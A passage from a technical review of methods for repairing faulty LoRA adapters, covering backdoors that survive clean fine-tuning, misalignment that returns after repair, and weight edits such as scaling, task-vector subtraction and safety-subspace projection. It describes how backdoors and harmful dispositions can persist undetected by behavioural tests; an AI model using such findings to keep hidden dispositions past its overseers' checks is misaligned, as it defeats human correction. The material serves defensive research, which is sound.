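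- ρ_tr limits how much the trigger can change the adapter's contribution, so that c·BA(x′ − x) is between −ρ_tr|c|σ_Δ and ρ_tr|c|σ_Δ.

In the worst case, the trigger reduces the adapter's support for the correct label from ρ_cl to ρ_eff = ρ_cl − ρ_tr. The margin is therefore at least

|c|(−ρ_bd σ_pre + s ρ_eff σ_Δ)

If ρ_eff is positive, the correct label wins whenever s is greater than

s* = (ρ_bd/ρ_eff)(σ_pre/σ_Δ)

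The paper assumes an inequality for ρ_bd, but its proof requires the reverse inequality. The result still holds when ρ_bd is the exact strength, as it is here.

As an example with invented values, let σ_pre = 20, σ_Δ = 0.5, ρ_bd = 0.3, ρ_cl = 0.5 and ρ_tr = 0.2, which gives ρ_eff = 0.3 and s* = 40. An adapter with α = 16 and rank 8 has a scaling factor of 2, so that factor would have to be 20 times as large to guarantee defeating the backdoor. A smaller increase might be enough, because the formula assumes the worst case.

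Luong and Chen tested the prediction by increasing s after training an adapter for LLaMA. Attack success stayed near its maximum at moderate values of s and dropped sharply at higher ones, consistent with the formula. Accuracy on clean inputs also fell at s = 128, so increasing s is a poor way to repair an adapter.

The paper's own method, RoRA, changes LoRA in three ways to try to strengthen the adapter and lower the threshold. It randomly drops part of the pretrained weights' contribution during training, so the adapter has to learn more of the clean task itself. It penalises overlap between the adapter and the singular directions of the pretrained weights, where the backdoor may lie. After training, it rescales the adapter in the top three layers until its largest singular value matches that of the frozen weights.

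The table gives attack success on LLaMA after training on clean data. The backdoor's trigger was the rare word "mn".

| Task | LoRA | Full fine-tuning | RoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 100% | 33.66% | 2.31% |
| Customer reviews (CR) | 100% | 99.58% | 4.37% |
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 100% | 100% | 30.24% |

Full fine-tuning can also fail to remove a backdoor. On the grammar task, it left attack success at 98% or more for all three models and both triggers that Luong and Chen report. On the same task, RoRA still left attack success at 74.90% for RoBERTa when the trigger was a whole sentence.

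The comparison somewhat favours RoRA, because its figures are the best of several runs, while the LoRA and full fine-tuning figures come from an earlier paper. That is unlikely to explain a difference of 100% against 2%. Choosing the dropout rate is a bigger difficulty. On LLaMA, a rate of 0.1 worked well, but 0.05 left attack success at 54%, and someone who doesn't know the trigger can't measure attack success. The rescaled update may also be strong enough to create intruder dimensions, and Luong and Chen measured accuracy only on the classification tasks.

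The theory covers a single linear layer. In all these experiments the backdoor was in the base model, so they are most relevant to someone who has merged a faulty adapter into the base model and trained a new adapter on top. If they instead keep training the faulty adapter, the weights that hold the fault can still change.

### Whether low rank is to blame

Zhao, Gan and colleagues (2024) give a simpler explanation in the earlier paper, *Defending Against Weight-Poisoning Backdoor Attacks for Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*. They argue that backdoors survive because methods such as LoRA train too few values to overwrite them. On LLaMA with a sentence as the trigger, attack success was 100% after clean training with LoRA and 14.19% after full fine-tuning. On RoBERTa, attack success averaged 90% with one version of prompt tuning and 59% with a second version that trains more values.

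A low rank doesn't make forgetting impossible. In Luong and Chen's experiments, RoRA removed most backdoors at ranks of 8 and 16, and was slightly less effective at 64. Training every weight isn't enough to guarantee forgetting either, as the failures of full fine-tuning on the grammar task show. But rank may still matter in ordinary LoRA, where a larger adapter might produce stronger updates.

Tests of RoRA's separate parts suggest that the training signal matters most. On its own, randomly dropping pretrained weights reduced the attack success rate for LLaMA on film reviews from 100% to 23% with the rare-word trigger and to 13% with the sentence trigger. The overlap penalty alone left it at 77% and 98%. A poisoned model often already does well on the clean task, so ordinary training gives the adapter few errors to correct, whereas dropping weights creates more.

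### Repeated texts and a skill that later training suppresses

A behaviour can also vanish from a model's answers while the model remains able to produce it. Sheikh (2026), in *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further*, studied this with mathematical reasoning, a useful skill. The base model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, already solved 94.7% of the test problems when Sheikh made it write out its reasoning first. Sheikh trained rank-32 adapters on the model's own correct solutions, in three ways:

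- The "drilled" adapter saw 579 solutions about eight times each.
- The "once-trained" adapter saw 4,480 solutions to different problems once each.
- The "fresh-solution" adapter saw the drilled adapter's problems equally often, but with a new solution nearly every time.

Sheikh then trained the same adapters on data that had little to do with mathematics. One later stage was a full pass over 8,544 everyday instructions. Two stress tests, one on instructions and one on puzzles with bare answers, used twenty updates at three times the learning rate. The table gives accuracy on the test problems.

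| Adapter | Before | Full pass | Instructions, stress test | Bare answers, stress test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drilled | 95.4% | 86.0% | 59.3% | 22.5% |
| Once-trained | 94.6% | 94.8% | 94.7% | 94.8% |
| Fresh-solution | 94.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 94.2% |

The fresh-solution adapter was trained on the same few problems as the drilled one and lost nothing, so repeating the texts caused the damage. The drilled adapter also lost more in repeat runs, in a 35-billion-parameter model, in a model from another family and on an arithmetic game. The size of the difference was much less predictable. In the instruction stress test, the drilled adapter lost between 12.6 and 61.1 points more than the once-trained one, depending on the run and the problems used.

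Five updates of reasoning training on new problems then closed 98% of the gap that the instruction stress test had opened between the two adapters. Twenty updates on examples that showed the format of reasoning but had almost no mathematical content worked just as well, so the recovery did not come from relearning the mathematics.

Prompting had mostly failed to bring the skill back. Adding the word "Wait" when the model stopped too early recovered 41% of the extra loss after the instruction stress test and 6.5% after the other. By the criterion Sheikh had set in advance, this meant the skill was gone, and only the retraining showed otherwise. An unwanted behaviour may likewise still be in the weights when testers can't bring it out with prompts.

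### Continuing the adapter or starting a new one

The same later training did far less damage when Sheikh merged the drilled adapter into the base weights and trained a new adapter on top.

| Later training | Drilled, same adapter | Drilled, new adapter | Once-trained, new adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full pass over instructions | 86.0% | 96.2% | 95.2% |
| Instructions, stress test | 59.3% | 86.4% | 95.1% |

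The new-adapter runs used different software, but this doesn't explain the protection, because the drilled model still lost 6.7 points over the full pass when Sheikh continued the old adapter in that software. The drilled model also lost more points than the once-trained one in the stress test with a new adapter, so some of the fragility seems to be in the merged weights. That stress-test result comes from a single run.

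Sheikh's explanation starts from how the product BA changes in a training step:

change in BA ≈ B(ΔA) + (ΔB)A

The Adam optimiser changes each entry of A and B by a similar amount, whatever its current size. The larger B and A already are, the more the same step changes their product. For example, if B and A are single numbers, both equal to 1, lowering each by 0.1 reduces the product from 1 to 0.81, a change of 0.19. If B is 2 and A is 1, the same step reduces the product from 2 to 1.71, a change of 0.29.

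Drilling had this effect on the real adapter. The drilled adapter's B matrices were about twice as large overall as the once-trained adapter's, at 27.8 against 14.2. Sheikh guesses that this is because repeated texts keep producing the same gradients, which add up instead of partly cancelling. The first five updates of the instruction stress test moved the drilled weights 2.4 times as far as the once-trained weights, or 1.7 times as far without the output layer. A new adapter starts with B at zero whichever model it is added to, so training it moves drilled and once-trained weights almost equally.

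The explanation is incomplete, because how far the weights move doesn't determine the size of the extra loss. At the normal learning rate, the drilled adapter's extra loss on instructions stayed between about 10 and 13 points from twenty updates to a full pass, even though its weights kept moving.

### What carries over to a harmful behaviour

A harmful behaviour that an adapter learned from many passes over a few texts may be fragile in the same way. If so, continued training could quickly remove it, and merging the adapter before the repair could protect it. No one has tested this directly on a harmful behaviour. Askin and colleagues repaired merged models, so merging does not make a repair impossible. But their good data directly opposed the fault, whereas Sheikh's later data was unrelated to the skill.

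Sheikh's results on replay (mixing some of the original texts into later training) suggest that a few bad examples left in the repair data might preserve a fault. When the original solutions made up 6.25% of the data in a gentler later stage, the drilled adapter lost hardly any more than the once-trained one. In the stress tests, replay reduced the drilled adapter's extra loss by 89% and 46%.

The comparison is weakest for behaviours that the base model never had, such as a planted backdoor or a memorised secret. Sheikh also taught the model an unfamiliar skill, multiplying five-digit numbers in base 7. Repetition mainly made the model learn less. Its accuracy was 37.9%, compared with 66.3% for the version trained once, and the instruction stress test removed the skill from all three versions. Emergent misalignment may be closer to the reasoning case, since the persona experiments suggest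 that the base model already contains much of the disposition.

Huang, Chen and Dong (*Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, 2026) provide more direct evidence about misalignment, although they used full fine-tuning instead of LoRA. They trained models on misaligned answers, then on benign answers until the misalignment rate fell back to about its original level, and then on the misaligned data again. The longer the first stage had lasted, the faster the models became misaligned again.

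The repaired models also differed measurably from the original ones. In Gemma-2-2B, after the longest first stage, the repaired model gave the tokens of the misaligned training answers about 20% more probability than the original model did. The increase appeared in all three runs, though it did not grow steadily with the length of the first stage. Anyone who still has the bad training data can use this comparison to look for traces that don't show in the model's answers.

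Huang and colleagues explain this by distinguishing how often a model gives harmful answers from which harmful answers it is most likely to give. For example, a model might initially give each of ten harmful answers with a probability of 1%, for a total of 10%. After bad training and repair, the total is again 10%, but one answer has 9% and the other nine share 1%. A test that counts harmful answers would give the original and repaired models the same score. But in the simplest version of their formula, further training on the favoured answer pushes the repaired model towards harmful behaviour nine times as strongly as it would the original.

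### Whether models drift back towards pretraining

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) argues more generally that later fine-tuning tends to return a model to its pretraining behaviour, and does so faster the further earlier fine-tuning had moved it. The paper calls this tendency elasticity. If it always held, almost any further training should help correct a faulty adapter on a sound base model, but the same tendency would hinder the repair of a fault that came from pretraining.

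Ji and colleagues treat a model as a way of compressing all its training data. They argue that training on a new dataset changes how well the model compresses each earlier one, by an amount inversely proportional to the earlier dataset's size. If the pretraining data were 10,000 times larger than the fine-tuning data, the model's fit to the fine-tuning data would change 10,000 times as much as its fit to the pretraining data. They compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the softer spring stretches further under the same force.

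The proof assumes a particular distribution of the data, which the paper gives as the theory's main limitation. It also describes a model trained on all the datasets together. In practice, fine-tuning comes after pretraining, when the pretraining data no longer supplies gradients, so the theorem doesn't explain what would pull the model back toward what it learned in pretraining.

The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Ji and colleagues trained Llama2-7B and Gemma-2B on 1,000 to 10,000 safe or positive examples, then on up to 2,000 unsafe or negative ones. Models trained on more positive examples performed better at first, but their performance fell faster and ended up worse. The effect was stronger in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

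In another experiment, copies of models saved during fine-tuning were trained on one another's answers. In all 27 comparisons, the training loss was lower when a later copy learned from an earlier one than when an earlier copy learned from a later one. Some differences were tiny, such as 0.1719 against 0.1721. The two directions also used different texts, so the earlier copies' answers may simply have been easier to predict.

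Huang and colleagues found the rapid return in both directions. Safe models quickly became unsafe when trained on unsafe answers, and misaligned models recovered within a few steps on benign data, however long the first stage had lasted. Models trained to refuse harmful requests with one fixed sentence lost their safety faster than models trained on varied refusals, even when the later training was on unrelated instructions. This fits Sheikh's finding that repeated texts make a skill fragile. Huang and colleagues add that a pull towards pretraining alone can't explain why the length of the first stage still matters after the behaviour has returned to its original level.

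Two other studies challenge elasticity more directly. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compared models whose pretraining data was chosen to influence their later alignment, and trained them further on harmless data after their usual post-training. The researchers found no signs of elasticity. The models generally kept the level of misalignment they had at the end of post-training, whatever their pretraining data.

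In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), extra alignment training made a model harder to change. The researchers used reinforcement learning to strengthen beneficial traits, then fine-tuned the model on harmful data. Its score on a test of misalignment fell by 0.08, compared with 0.36 for the same model without the reinforcement learning. On a set of alignment questions, the scores fell by 0.07 and 0.46. Elasticity would instead predict a faster fall for the more thoroughly aligned model.

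The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and suggest that large amounts of reinforcement learning may entrench behaviour more generally. If so, an adapter that learned to cheat through long reinforcement learning might be harder to repair than one that was trained to imitate a few thousand bad answers, even if both misbehave equally often.

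## Editing the weights of a trained adapter

The owner of a faulty adapter can also edit its weights without training it further. Most of these edits take little computing time and some need no data, which makes them attractive for adapters downloaded from a public hub. But each edit relies on an assumption about where the fault lies in the weights. If the assumption is wrong, the edit may leave the fault in place or remove it along with what made the adapter useful.

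| Edit | What it needs | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling the whole adapter down | A test for the fault and a test for the useful task | Both fade together |
| Deleting or compressing singular directions | The same two tests | One direction often carries good and bad effects |
| Subtracting a second adapter | Examples of the bad behaviour and a training run | Loss of fluency and other general skills |
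| Projecting onto a safety subspace | The model's weights from before and after its safety training | The subspace may hold useful skills too |

### Scaling and compressing the whole adapter

The simplest edit multiplies the adapter's update by a number t:

W′ = W + t·sBA

Multiplying the adapter's weight update by a factor t gives the adapter as trained at t = 1 and the base model at t = 0. The adapter's effects on the output may fade at different rates as t falls, because later layers don't respond in proportion to the change. Scaling can therefore remove a fault while keeping a useful skill only if the fault fades first.

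In *The Behavioral Rate of Fine-Tuning*, David, Caillon and Allauzen (2026) found that compressing a faulty adapter made the model more accurate than it was with the full adapter or with no adapter. They trained rank-16 adapters on 32,000 mathematics problems, each paired with its correct final answer but the worked explanation of a different problem. This training cut Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, from 77.6% to 23.7%. They then removed half of the adapter's rank directions and stored the remaining numbers at one bit each. With the compressed adapter, the model scored 82.9%, almost the same as with an adapter trained on the right explanations (83.2%).

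The damage and recovery appeared at every size of Qwen2.5 tested on this task. The compressed adapter in the table keeps only the strongest singular direction, stored at one bit per number.

| Model size | Base model | Faulty adapter | Compressed faulty adapter | Adapter trained on correct data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 23.0% | 9.4% | 25.0% | 45.2% |
| 1.5B | 51.6% | 13.6% | 59.0% | 67.6% |
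| 3B | 60.4% | 17.4% | 71.0% | 74.0% |
| 7B | 75.6% | 22.8% | 80.8% | 81.0% |

In the smallest model, compression mostly just undid the damage. The larger models gained more, perhaps because they already had most of the skill and needed only a small adjustment. The 14- and 32-billion-parameter models also improved at tagging financial data, from 53.0% to 73.8% and from 51.8% to 74.4% respectively. Their faulty adapters had been trained on answers that belonged to other items.

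### Why a smaller update can beat both extremes

David and colleagues explain this with a quadratic approximation. If t is the scale of the update, accuracy near the base model is roughly

accuracy(t) ≈ accuracy(0) + gt − ½ht²

Here g is how fast accuracy rises at first and h is how strongly the curve bends down. If both are positive, accuracy peaks at t = g/h, and every scale between 0 and 2g/h gives higher accuracy than the base model. Training doesn't stop at the peak, because it minimises the loss on training data whose target outputs are mismatched explanations.

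Setting g to 46 and h to 200 reproduces the Qwen2.5-7B results. The full adapter scores 77.6 + 46 − 100 = 23.6%, the peak is 82.9% at t = 0.23, and any scale between 0 and 0.46 beats the base model. A curve with two adjustable numbers can fit any such pair of scores, so this illustrates the argument but doesn't test it.

Compressing the adapter to one bit per number also shrinks the update. It keeps each number's sign but gives every number in a row the same size. For example, the row (4, 1, −1) becomes (2, 2, −2), which is only two thirds as strong along the original direction. If both B and A shrink this much, their product keeps about 44% of its strength along its original direction.

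Several controls show how much of the recovery comes from this shrinkage. In one adapter, the strongest singular direction alone scored 81.4% at one bit per number but 39.6% at 16 bits. Rescaling the 16-bit version made up most of the difference. The next table gives averages over three training runs.

| What remained of the faulty adapter | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|
| Everything, 16 bits | 23.8% |
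| Everything, scaled to the size of the strongest direction | 23.9% |
| Everything except the strongest direction, 16 bits | 30.9% |
| Strongest direction, 16 bits | 42.8% |
| Everything, one bit | 65.1% |
| A random rank-1 projection, 16 bits | 80.1% |
| Strongest direction, one bit | 83.2% |

The random projection is the most informative control. It recovers almost everything without selecting good directions or avoiding bad ones, probably because it keeps so little of the update. Scaling the whole adapter (second row) did nothing, which seems to contradict this, but that scaling was slight if the strongest direction accounts for most of the adapter's size. Updates of equal size still did not score exactly the same, and one-bit storage kept a small advantage over plain scaling.

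### Which directions hold the damage

David and colleagues also tested every unbroken run of singular directions, such as the third to the eighth, at full precision. Runs that included the strongest directions generally did badly. Directions in the middle of the order helped, and the weakest made little difference. In Mistral-7B-Instruct, runs that included the strongest direction averaged 24.0%, just below the base model's 25.0%, while runs that started somewhat further down the order averaged between 28.7% and 31.8%.

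Deleting only the strongest direction in Qwen2.5-7B raised accuracy from 23.8% to just 30.9%, so the damage must extend over several directions. Choosing which directions to keep also requires correct examples. The researchers scored the candidates on 128 problems kept out of training, and the best candidates on another 128.

A small example shows why deletion often costs something. Suppose a rank-2 adapter has s = 1 and the product

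BA = matrix with rows (2, 0) and (0, 1.5)

Its singular values are 2 and 1.5. A bad input (1, 0) produces the harmful change (2, 0), which lies entirely along the stronger direction. A good input (0.6, 0.8) produces the useful change (1.2, 1.2), which has equal components along both directions.

| Edit | Change for the bad input | Change for the good input |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 0) | (1.2, 1.2) |
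| Halve the stronger direction | (1, 0) | (0.6, 1.2) |
| Delete the stronger direction | (0, 0) | (0, 1.2) |
| Replace BA with rows (0, 1.5) and (0, 1.5) | (0, 0) | (1.2, 1.2) |

Deleting the stronger direction removes the harmful change and half of the useful one. The last edit removes only the harmful change, but finding it requires knowing both inputs, not just the singular values. This edit also gets harder as the inputs become more alike. If the good input were (0.995, 0.1), the replacement would need entries about ten times as large as the change it has to produce, and it would alter the outputs for other inputs more.

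Training an adapter at a higher rank may make its good and bad parts easier to separate afterwards. When David and colleagues trained faulty adapters at rank 1 and compressed them, accuracy reached about 60%. Adapters trained at ranks 2 to 16 reached 78% to 81% after compression to the same final size.

### What compression keeps

Compression is a poor general method for removing what an adapter has learned, because a well-learned fault could survive it as easily as the improvement from fine-tuning does. David and colleagues define an adapter's behavioural rate as the smallest file, in bits per adapter value, that keeps 90% of that improvement. For mathematics on Qwen2.5-7B, the rate was 0.41 bits, about a fortieth of the size at 16 bits.

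The rate depends on the base model as well as the data. The same mathematics data needed 1.03 bits on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. For the same amount of training, more varied examples raised the rate. The researchers had some success predicting the rate within a single base model from the gradients of the training examples, but these predictions didn't carry over reliably to other models.

The size of a change to the weights is also a poor guide to its effect. Near one bit per value, two compression methods had similar relative errors of 0.54 and 0.56, but the first kept 3% of the improvement and the second kept 86%. The first method had dropped rows of the matrices that contributed little to the numerical error but mattered to the model's behaviour. Reducing precision in the last third of the layers did more harm than reducing it equally elsewhere.

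Once an adapter exists, its rate follows closely from how far it can shrink:

rate ≈ α₉₀/γ

Here α₉₀ is the smallest scale that keeps 90% of the improvement, and γ is the share of the update's strength that remains along its original direction after one-bit storage. If α₉₀ is 0.2 and γ is 0.45, the rate is about 0.44 bits. The rule's typical error was 0.068 bits on 42 adapters that the researchers had not used to set it, although they already knew those adapters' rates when they devised the rule.

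Measuring α₉₀ took only five scales and 64 examples. The owner of a faulty adapter could run the same test on both the useful task and the fault to find out whether any scale preserves the task while removing the fault.

### Whether this would work for a harmful disposition

The mathematics result doesn't transfer directly to emergent misalignment. A small step along the faulty update improved GSM8K accuracy because the base model had room to improve. The original models in the misalignment experiments gave almost no misaligned answers, so the best scale on that measure is zero. Scaling could still help if the model kept the useful skill at a scale that removed the misalignment.

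How well scaling down an adapter works probably depends on the fine-tuning data. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, adapters had learned most of the insecure-coding task before misalignment became significant, but less than half of the medical-advice task. Scaling down a finished adapter isn't the same as stopping its training early, but if the two have similar effects, scaling would work much better for the insecure-coding adapters than for the medical-advice ones.

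Scaling down an adapter may also hide a disposition without removing it. Some models trained to give only bad medical advice showed general misalignment only when their adapters were scaled up. Similarly, an adapter that passes its tests at t = 0.3 could still contain the direction that caused the problem, and later training could strengthen it. Truncation can't repair the rank-1 adapters that caused emergent misalignment, because removing their only direction deletes the whole adapter.

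David and colleagues corrupted their data deliberately and leave open whether naturally occurring errors have the same structure. Some of their evidence for good side effects is weaker than it looks. On harder mathematics, the compressed faulty adapter kept 97% of the base model's accuracy, while the adapter trained on correct data kept only 44%. But the adapter trained on correct data scored 1.1% on multiple-choice questions in high-school mathematics, far below the 25% expected from guessing. The test allowed only 32 tokens for an answer, so that adapter was probably writing out solutions and reaching the limit before it gave a letter. Compression may have preserved the base model's tendency to answer with a letter more than its mathematical ability.

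### Subtracting a second adapter

Someone who has examples of the bad behaviour, or can generate them, can aim the edit more precisely. *Editing models with task arithmetic* introduced the task vector, which is a model's weights after fine-tuning on a task minus its weights before. Adding the vector strengthens the task and subtracting it weakens the task. For a LoRA adapter, the task vector is the scaled product sBA. To remove a fault, the owner trains a second adapter on the bad behaviour and computes

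W′ = W + s(B₁A₁ − λB₂A₂)

where λ controls the strength of the subtraction. The subtraction has to use the products. Subtracting the matrices separately gives

(B₁ − B₂)(A₁ − A₂) = B₁A₁ − B₁A₂ − B₂A₁ + B₂A₂

which adds the bad product instead of removing it, along with two mixed terms. Suppose each matrix is a single number, with B₁ = 2, A₁ = 3, B₂ = 1 and A₂ = 2. The products are 6 and 2, so the right answer is 4. Separate subtraction gives 1 × 1 = 1.

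Reversing the sign of every number in an adapter doesn't work either, because the two minus signs cancel when A and B are multiplied. *Composing Parameter-Efficient Modules with Arithmetic Operations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2023) therefore reverses only B, and combines adapters by adding their matrices. In the example this gives (2 − 1)(3 + 2) = 5, which is closer but still includes mixed terms. If both adapters had the same A, the result would be twice the wanted difference, which a scaling factor could correct. The paper's adapters usually started from the same random A, and combinations were slightly less effective when the starting values differed.

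Placing B₁ and −λB₂ side by side, and A₁ above A₂, also subtracts the second adapter exactly, because the product of the combined matrices is B₁A₁ − λB₂A₂. Combining two rank-16 adapters this way gives one of rank 32. Singular value decomposition can reduce it to rank 16 again, but this discards whatever the directions with the smallest singular values held.

Zhang and colleagues tested subtraction on toxic language. They trained an adapter for GPT-2 Large on toxic comments, reversed the sign of its weight update, and attached it to the original model. The share of toxic text fell from 5.8% to 0.1%, and perplexity on encyclopedia text rose only from 16.44 to 16.67.

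The experiment on Alpaca-LoRA, an adapter that makes the LLaMA model follow instructions, used a more careful design. It continued training the existing adapter on 26,792 toxic examples, then subtracted 0.4 times the resulting change from the original adapter. On 100 toxic instructions, the number of toxic answers fell from 20 to 6. On 100 ordinary instructions, the average helpfulness score fell from 7.87 to 7.63 out of 10. This design suits a faulty adapter because the change contains less of what the adapter had already learned than a second adapter trained from scratch would.

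### Subtracting only what differs

A model needs grammar and a sense of narrative even to write falsehoods, so an adapter trained on false answers also contains useful skills. *Separate the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2023) found that subtracting the whole adapter makes text repetitive as the scaling factor λ rises. Its method, Ext-Sub, tries to subtract only the part of the bad adapter that differs from a good one.

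It works on the products, one row at a time. Let p be a row of the good adapter's product and q the same row of the bad one's. The method scales both to length one and adds them, which gives a direction halfway between them. It treats the part of q along this direction as general skill and subtracts only the rest:

new row = p − λ(q − part of q along the halfway direction)

For example, let p = (1, 0), q = (0.6, 0.8) and λ = 1. Plain subtraction gives (0.4, −0.8), which loses 60% of the good row's strength in its own direction. The part of q along the halfway direction is (0.8, 0.4), so Ext-Sub subtracts only the remainder, (−0.2, 0.4). This gives (1.2, −0.4), which increases the good row's strength in its own direction by 20%.

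The assumption about general skill is questionable, because Ext-Sub finds a halfway direction even for two rows at right angles, which have nothing in common. The measured gains are also small. On a test of common misconceptions, a LLaMA-7B adapter gave true answers 31.3% of the time. Plain subtraction raised this to 32.3% at its best setting, and Ext-Sub raised it to 34.6% at its best. With a second instruction dataset, the figures were 25.0% for the original adapter, 24.8% with plain subtraction and 25.5% with Ext-Sub. Ext-Sub's clearer advantage is that it allowed much larger values of λ before the text deteriorated.

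Another way to cancel shared skills is to train two models on contrasting data and use the difference between their weights. *Controllable Style Arithmetic with Language Models* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) does this for writing style and adds the difference to a base model at a chosen strength. For a harmful adapter, the natural contrast would be between bad and correct answers to the same questions, matched in length and format. The difference between adapters trained on each set should contain less of the subject matter than an adapter trained on bad answers alone.

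Neither the toxicity nor the truthfulness experiments repaired an adapter that had learned good and bad behaviour from one mixed dataset. The weights of such an adapter also contain mixed terms produced by the good and bad examples together, as the rank-1 example in the first section showed. A second adapter trained only on the bad examples won't contain those terms, so subtracting it can't reproduce an adapter trained only on the good examples.

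### Projecting onto a safety subspace

Projection methods need no bad examples. They use the fact that developers often publish a language model both before and after the training that teaches it to chat and refuse harmful requests. Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, take the difference for each weight matrix:

V = W_aligned − W_unaligned

They treat the output directions of V as related to safety and compute

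C = VVᵀ/‖V‖

where ‖V‖ is the Frobenius norm. For each adapted matrix, they compare the update BA with CBA using cosine similarity. If the similarity is below a threshold τ, they replace BA with CBA. Otherwise they leave it alone.

The table gives results for Llama-2-7B-Chat. The task score is a quality rating out of 10 in the first and last rows and measures overlap with reference summaries in the middle row.

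| Training data | Task score, before and after | Harmful requests not refused, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 4.54 → 6.34 | 95.8% → 3.0% |
| 1,000 summaries and 100 harmful examples | 50.7% → 49.8% | 45.5% → 8.8% |
| 50,098 ordinary instructions | 5.06 → 5.62 | 86.7% → 6.7% |

In the first row, deleting the adapter would have had almost the same effect as Safe LoRA, since the original chat model scored 6.31 and failed to refuse 3.0% of harmful requests. This may be because C multiplies each output direction by σ²/‖V‖, where σ is its singular value in V, whereas a true projection leaves some directions untouched and deletes the rest. If V had 4,096 equal singular values of 0.05, its norm would be 3.2, and C would shrink every part of the update to less than a thousandth of its strength.

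The middle row is better evidence, because the adapter could still summarise. Hsu and colleagues replaced only seven of the 64 adapted matrices, and the result was about as safe as an adapter trained on the summaries alone, which failed to refuse 9.7% of harmful requests. Replacing more matrices generally lowered the task score further, and Llama-3-8B needed about 35% of them replaced. A simpler option for someone with the training data is to mix in safety examples. Adding only ten, or 10% of the number of harmful examples, gave an adapter that scored 50.2% on summaries and failed to refuse 10.3% of harmful requests.

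### Shrinking directions instead of deleting them

Marchenko Breneur, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *CSULoRA*, use the same difference V but avoid an all-or-nothing choice. They take V's strongest input and output directions, enough to cover 95% of its squared size. They then split the adapter's update into four blocks, according to whether the inputs and the outputs lie inside those directions. The block that lies inside on both sides stays as it is. Each other block b shrinks by a factor

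γ_b = 1/(1 + E_b/E_ref)

where E_b is the block's squared size and E_ref is the squared size of the untouched block plus 5% of the total. Suppose the untouched block has 10% of the total, two others have 20% each and the last has 50%. E_ref is then 15%, so the two middle blocks keep 43% of their strength and the last keeps 23%. The whole update shrinks to about 45% of its original size.

The researchers trained rank-16 adapters on 19,000 examples of following detailed instructions and 1,000 unsafe examples. The figures for unsafe answers are the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse.

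| Method | Llama-3.2-3B, task | Llama-3.2-3B, unsafe | Gemma-3-4B, task | Gemma-3-4B, unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adapter | 73.6% | 2.7% | 76.5% | 2.5% |
| Ordinary LoRA | 83.0% | 60.6% | 84.4% | 48.9% |
| Safe LoRA | 80.9% | 62.1% | 85.1% | 4.0% |
| RESTA | 66.5% | 5.2% | 63.6% | 6.5% |
| CSULoRA | 79.2% | 1.7% | 85.8% | 1.4% |

RESTA, which adds a safety task vector to the model, restored most refusals but left both models worse at the task than they were without an adapter. Three other methods, which prune layers or change how the adapter trains, left 41% to 72% of harmful requests unrefused. CSULoRA did best on safety in both models and kept 60% of the task improvement on Llama and all of it on Gemma.

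Safe LoRA's failure on Llama shows that the method depends heavily on its threshold. Marchenko Breneur and colleagues used the default of 0.5, and found that 0.35 replaced very few matrices. *SafeMERGE* (2025) instead tunes the threshold between 0.1 and 1.0 for each model. Tuning the threshold this way requires a test that can detect the fault, so the method needs more data than it first appears to.

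CSULoRA's results come from one training run per model. A program counted refusals by searching for typical phrases and did not judge whether the other answers were harmful. The comparison also lacks an important control, in which the whole adapter is scaled to the same size as CSULoRA's edited version. CSULoRA can shrink an adapter a great deal, and David and colleagues' results show that shrinkage alone can remove damage, so this control would show whether the choice of directions matters.

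### Whether safety has directions of its own

There is good reason to doubt that it does. In *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) fully fine-tuned five Llama and Qwen models on mathematics, on harmful answers, and on a mixture with 20% harmful data. They then kept or removed the parts of each update along the strongest directions of V.

Those directions influenced both good and bad behaviour more than random ones did. Training Qwen2.5-1.5B on the mixture raised its mathematics accuracy from 47% to 60% and its harmfulness from 1.55 to 2.16 on a scale of 1 to 5. Keeping only the part of the update along the strongest half of the directions gave 55% and 1.80, compared with 52% and 1.68 for a random half. Removing the strongest directions lowered both accuracy and harmfulness, and no single layer separated the two.

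The researchers also compared the main directions of different updates. If safety had its own subspace, the update from harmful training should overlap most with the update from alignment training, since both change safety. In the aligned models, it overlapped most with the update from mathematics training. In models trained only on safe answers, the update from that safety training overlapped far more with mathematics training than with harmful training.

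These findings conflict with the idea behind Safe LoRA and CSULoRA more than with their results. Moderately weakening the update may make a model refuse harmful requests again while preserving most of its task skill. If so, many ways of shrinking an adapter would seem to target safety, whether or not the chosen directions relate to it. The studies also differ in their training methods and measures of harm, so they don't settle the question.

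Even if projection works as intended, it addresses only one kind of fault. V records what changed when developers turned a base model into a chat model, so projection may help restore refusals that fine-tuning weakened. V contains nothing about a false fact or a private string in one customer's dataset, and there is no particular reason to expect it to separate a backdoor in a classifier from the classifier's ordinary skill. The Safe LoRA and CSULoRA experiments measured refusals and general task performance, so the effect of these methods on emergent misalignment is unknown.

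## Deleting the influence of chosen examples

Shrinking or projecting an adapter aims to change its behaviour. An owner who knows which training examples to remove, either from a deletion request or from tracing a fault to them, can aim for the stricter goal of an adapter that those examples never influenced. Researchers call these examples the forget set and the rest of the training data the retain set. Exact unlearning produces a model that could have come from training on the retain set alone. Approximate unlearning adjusts the trained model until it behaves roughly like such a model, but doesn't guarantee a match.

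### Retraining without the forget set

The simplest exact method is to delete the adapter and train a new one on the retain set, starting from the original base model. This takes far less computation than removing data from the base model. *AdapterSwap* (Fleshman, Khan and colleagues, 2024) trained each Falcon-7B adapter on a single GPU, whereas pretraining the model had taken 384 GPUs.

Retraining without the forget set saves little time over the original fine-tuning run. Training an adapter still sends every example through the whole base model, so training time depends mainly on the amount of data. If the forget set has 300 of 6,000 examples, retraining takes about 95% as long as the first run.

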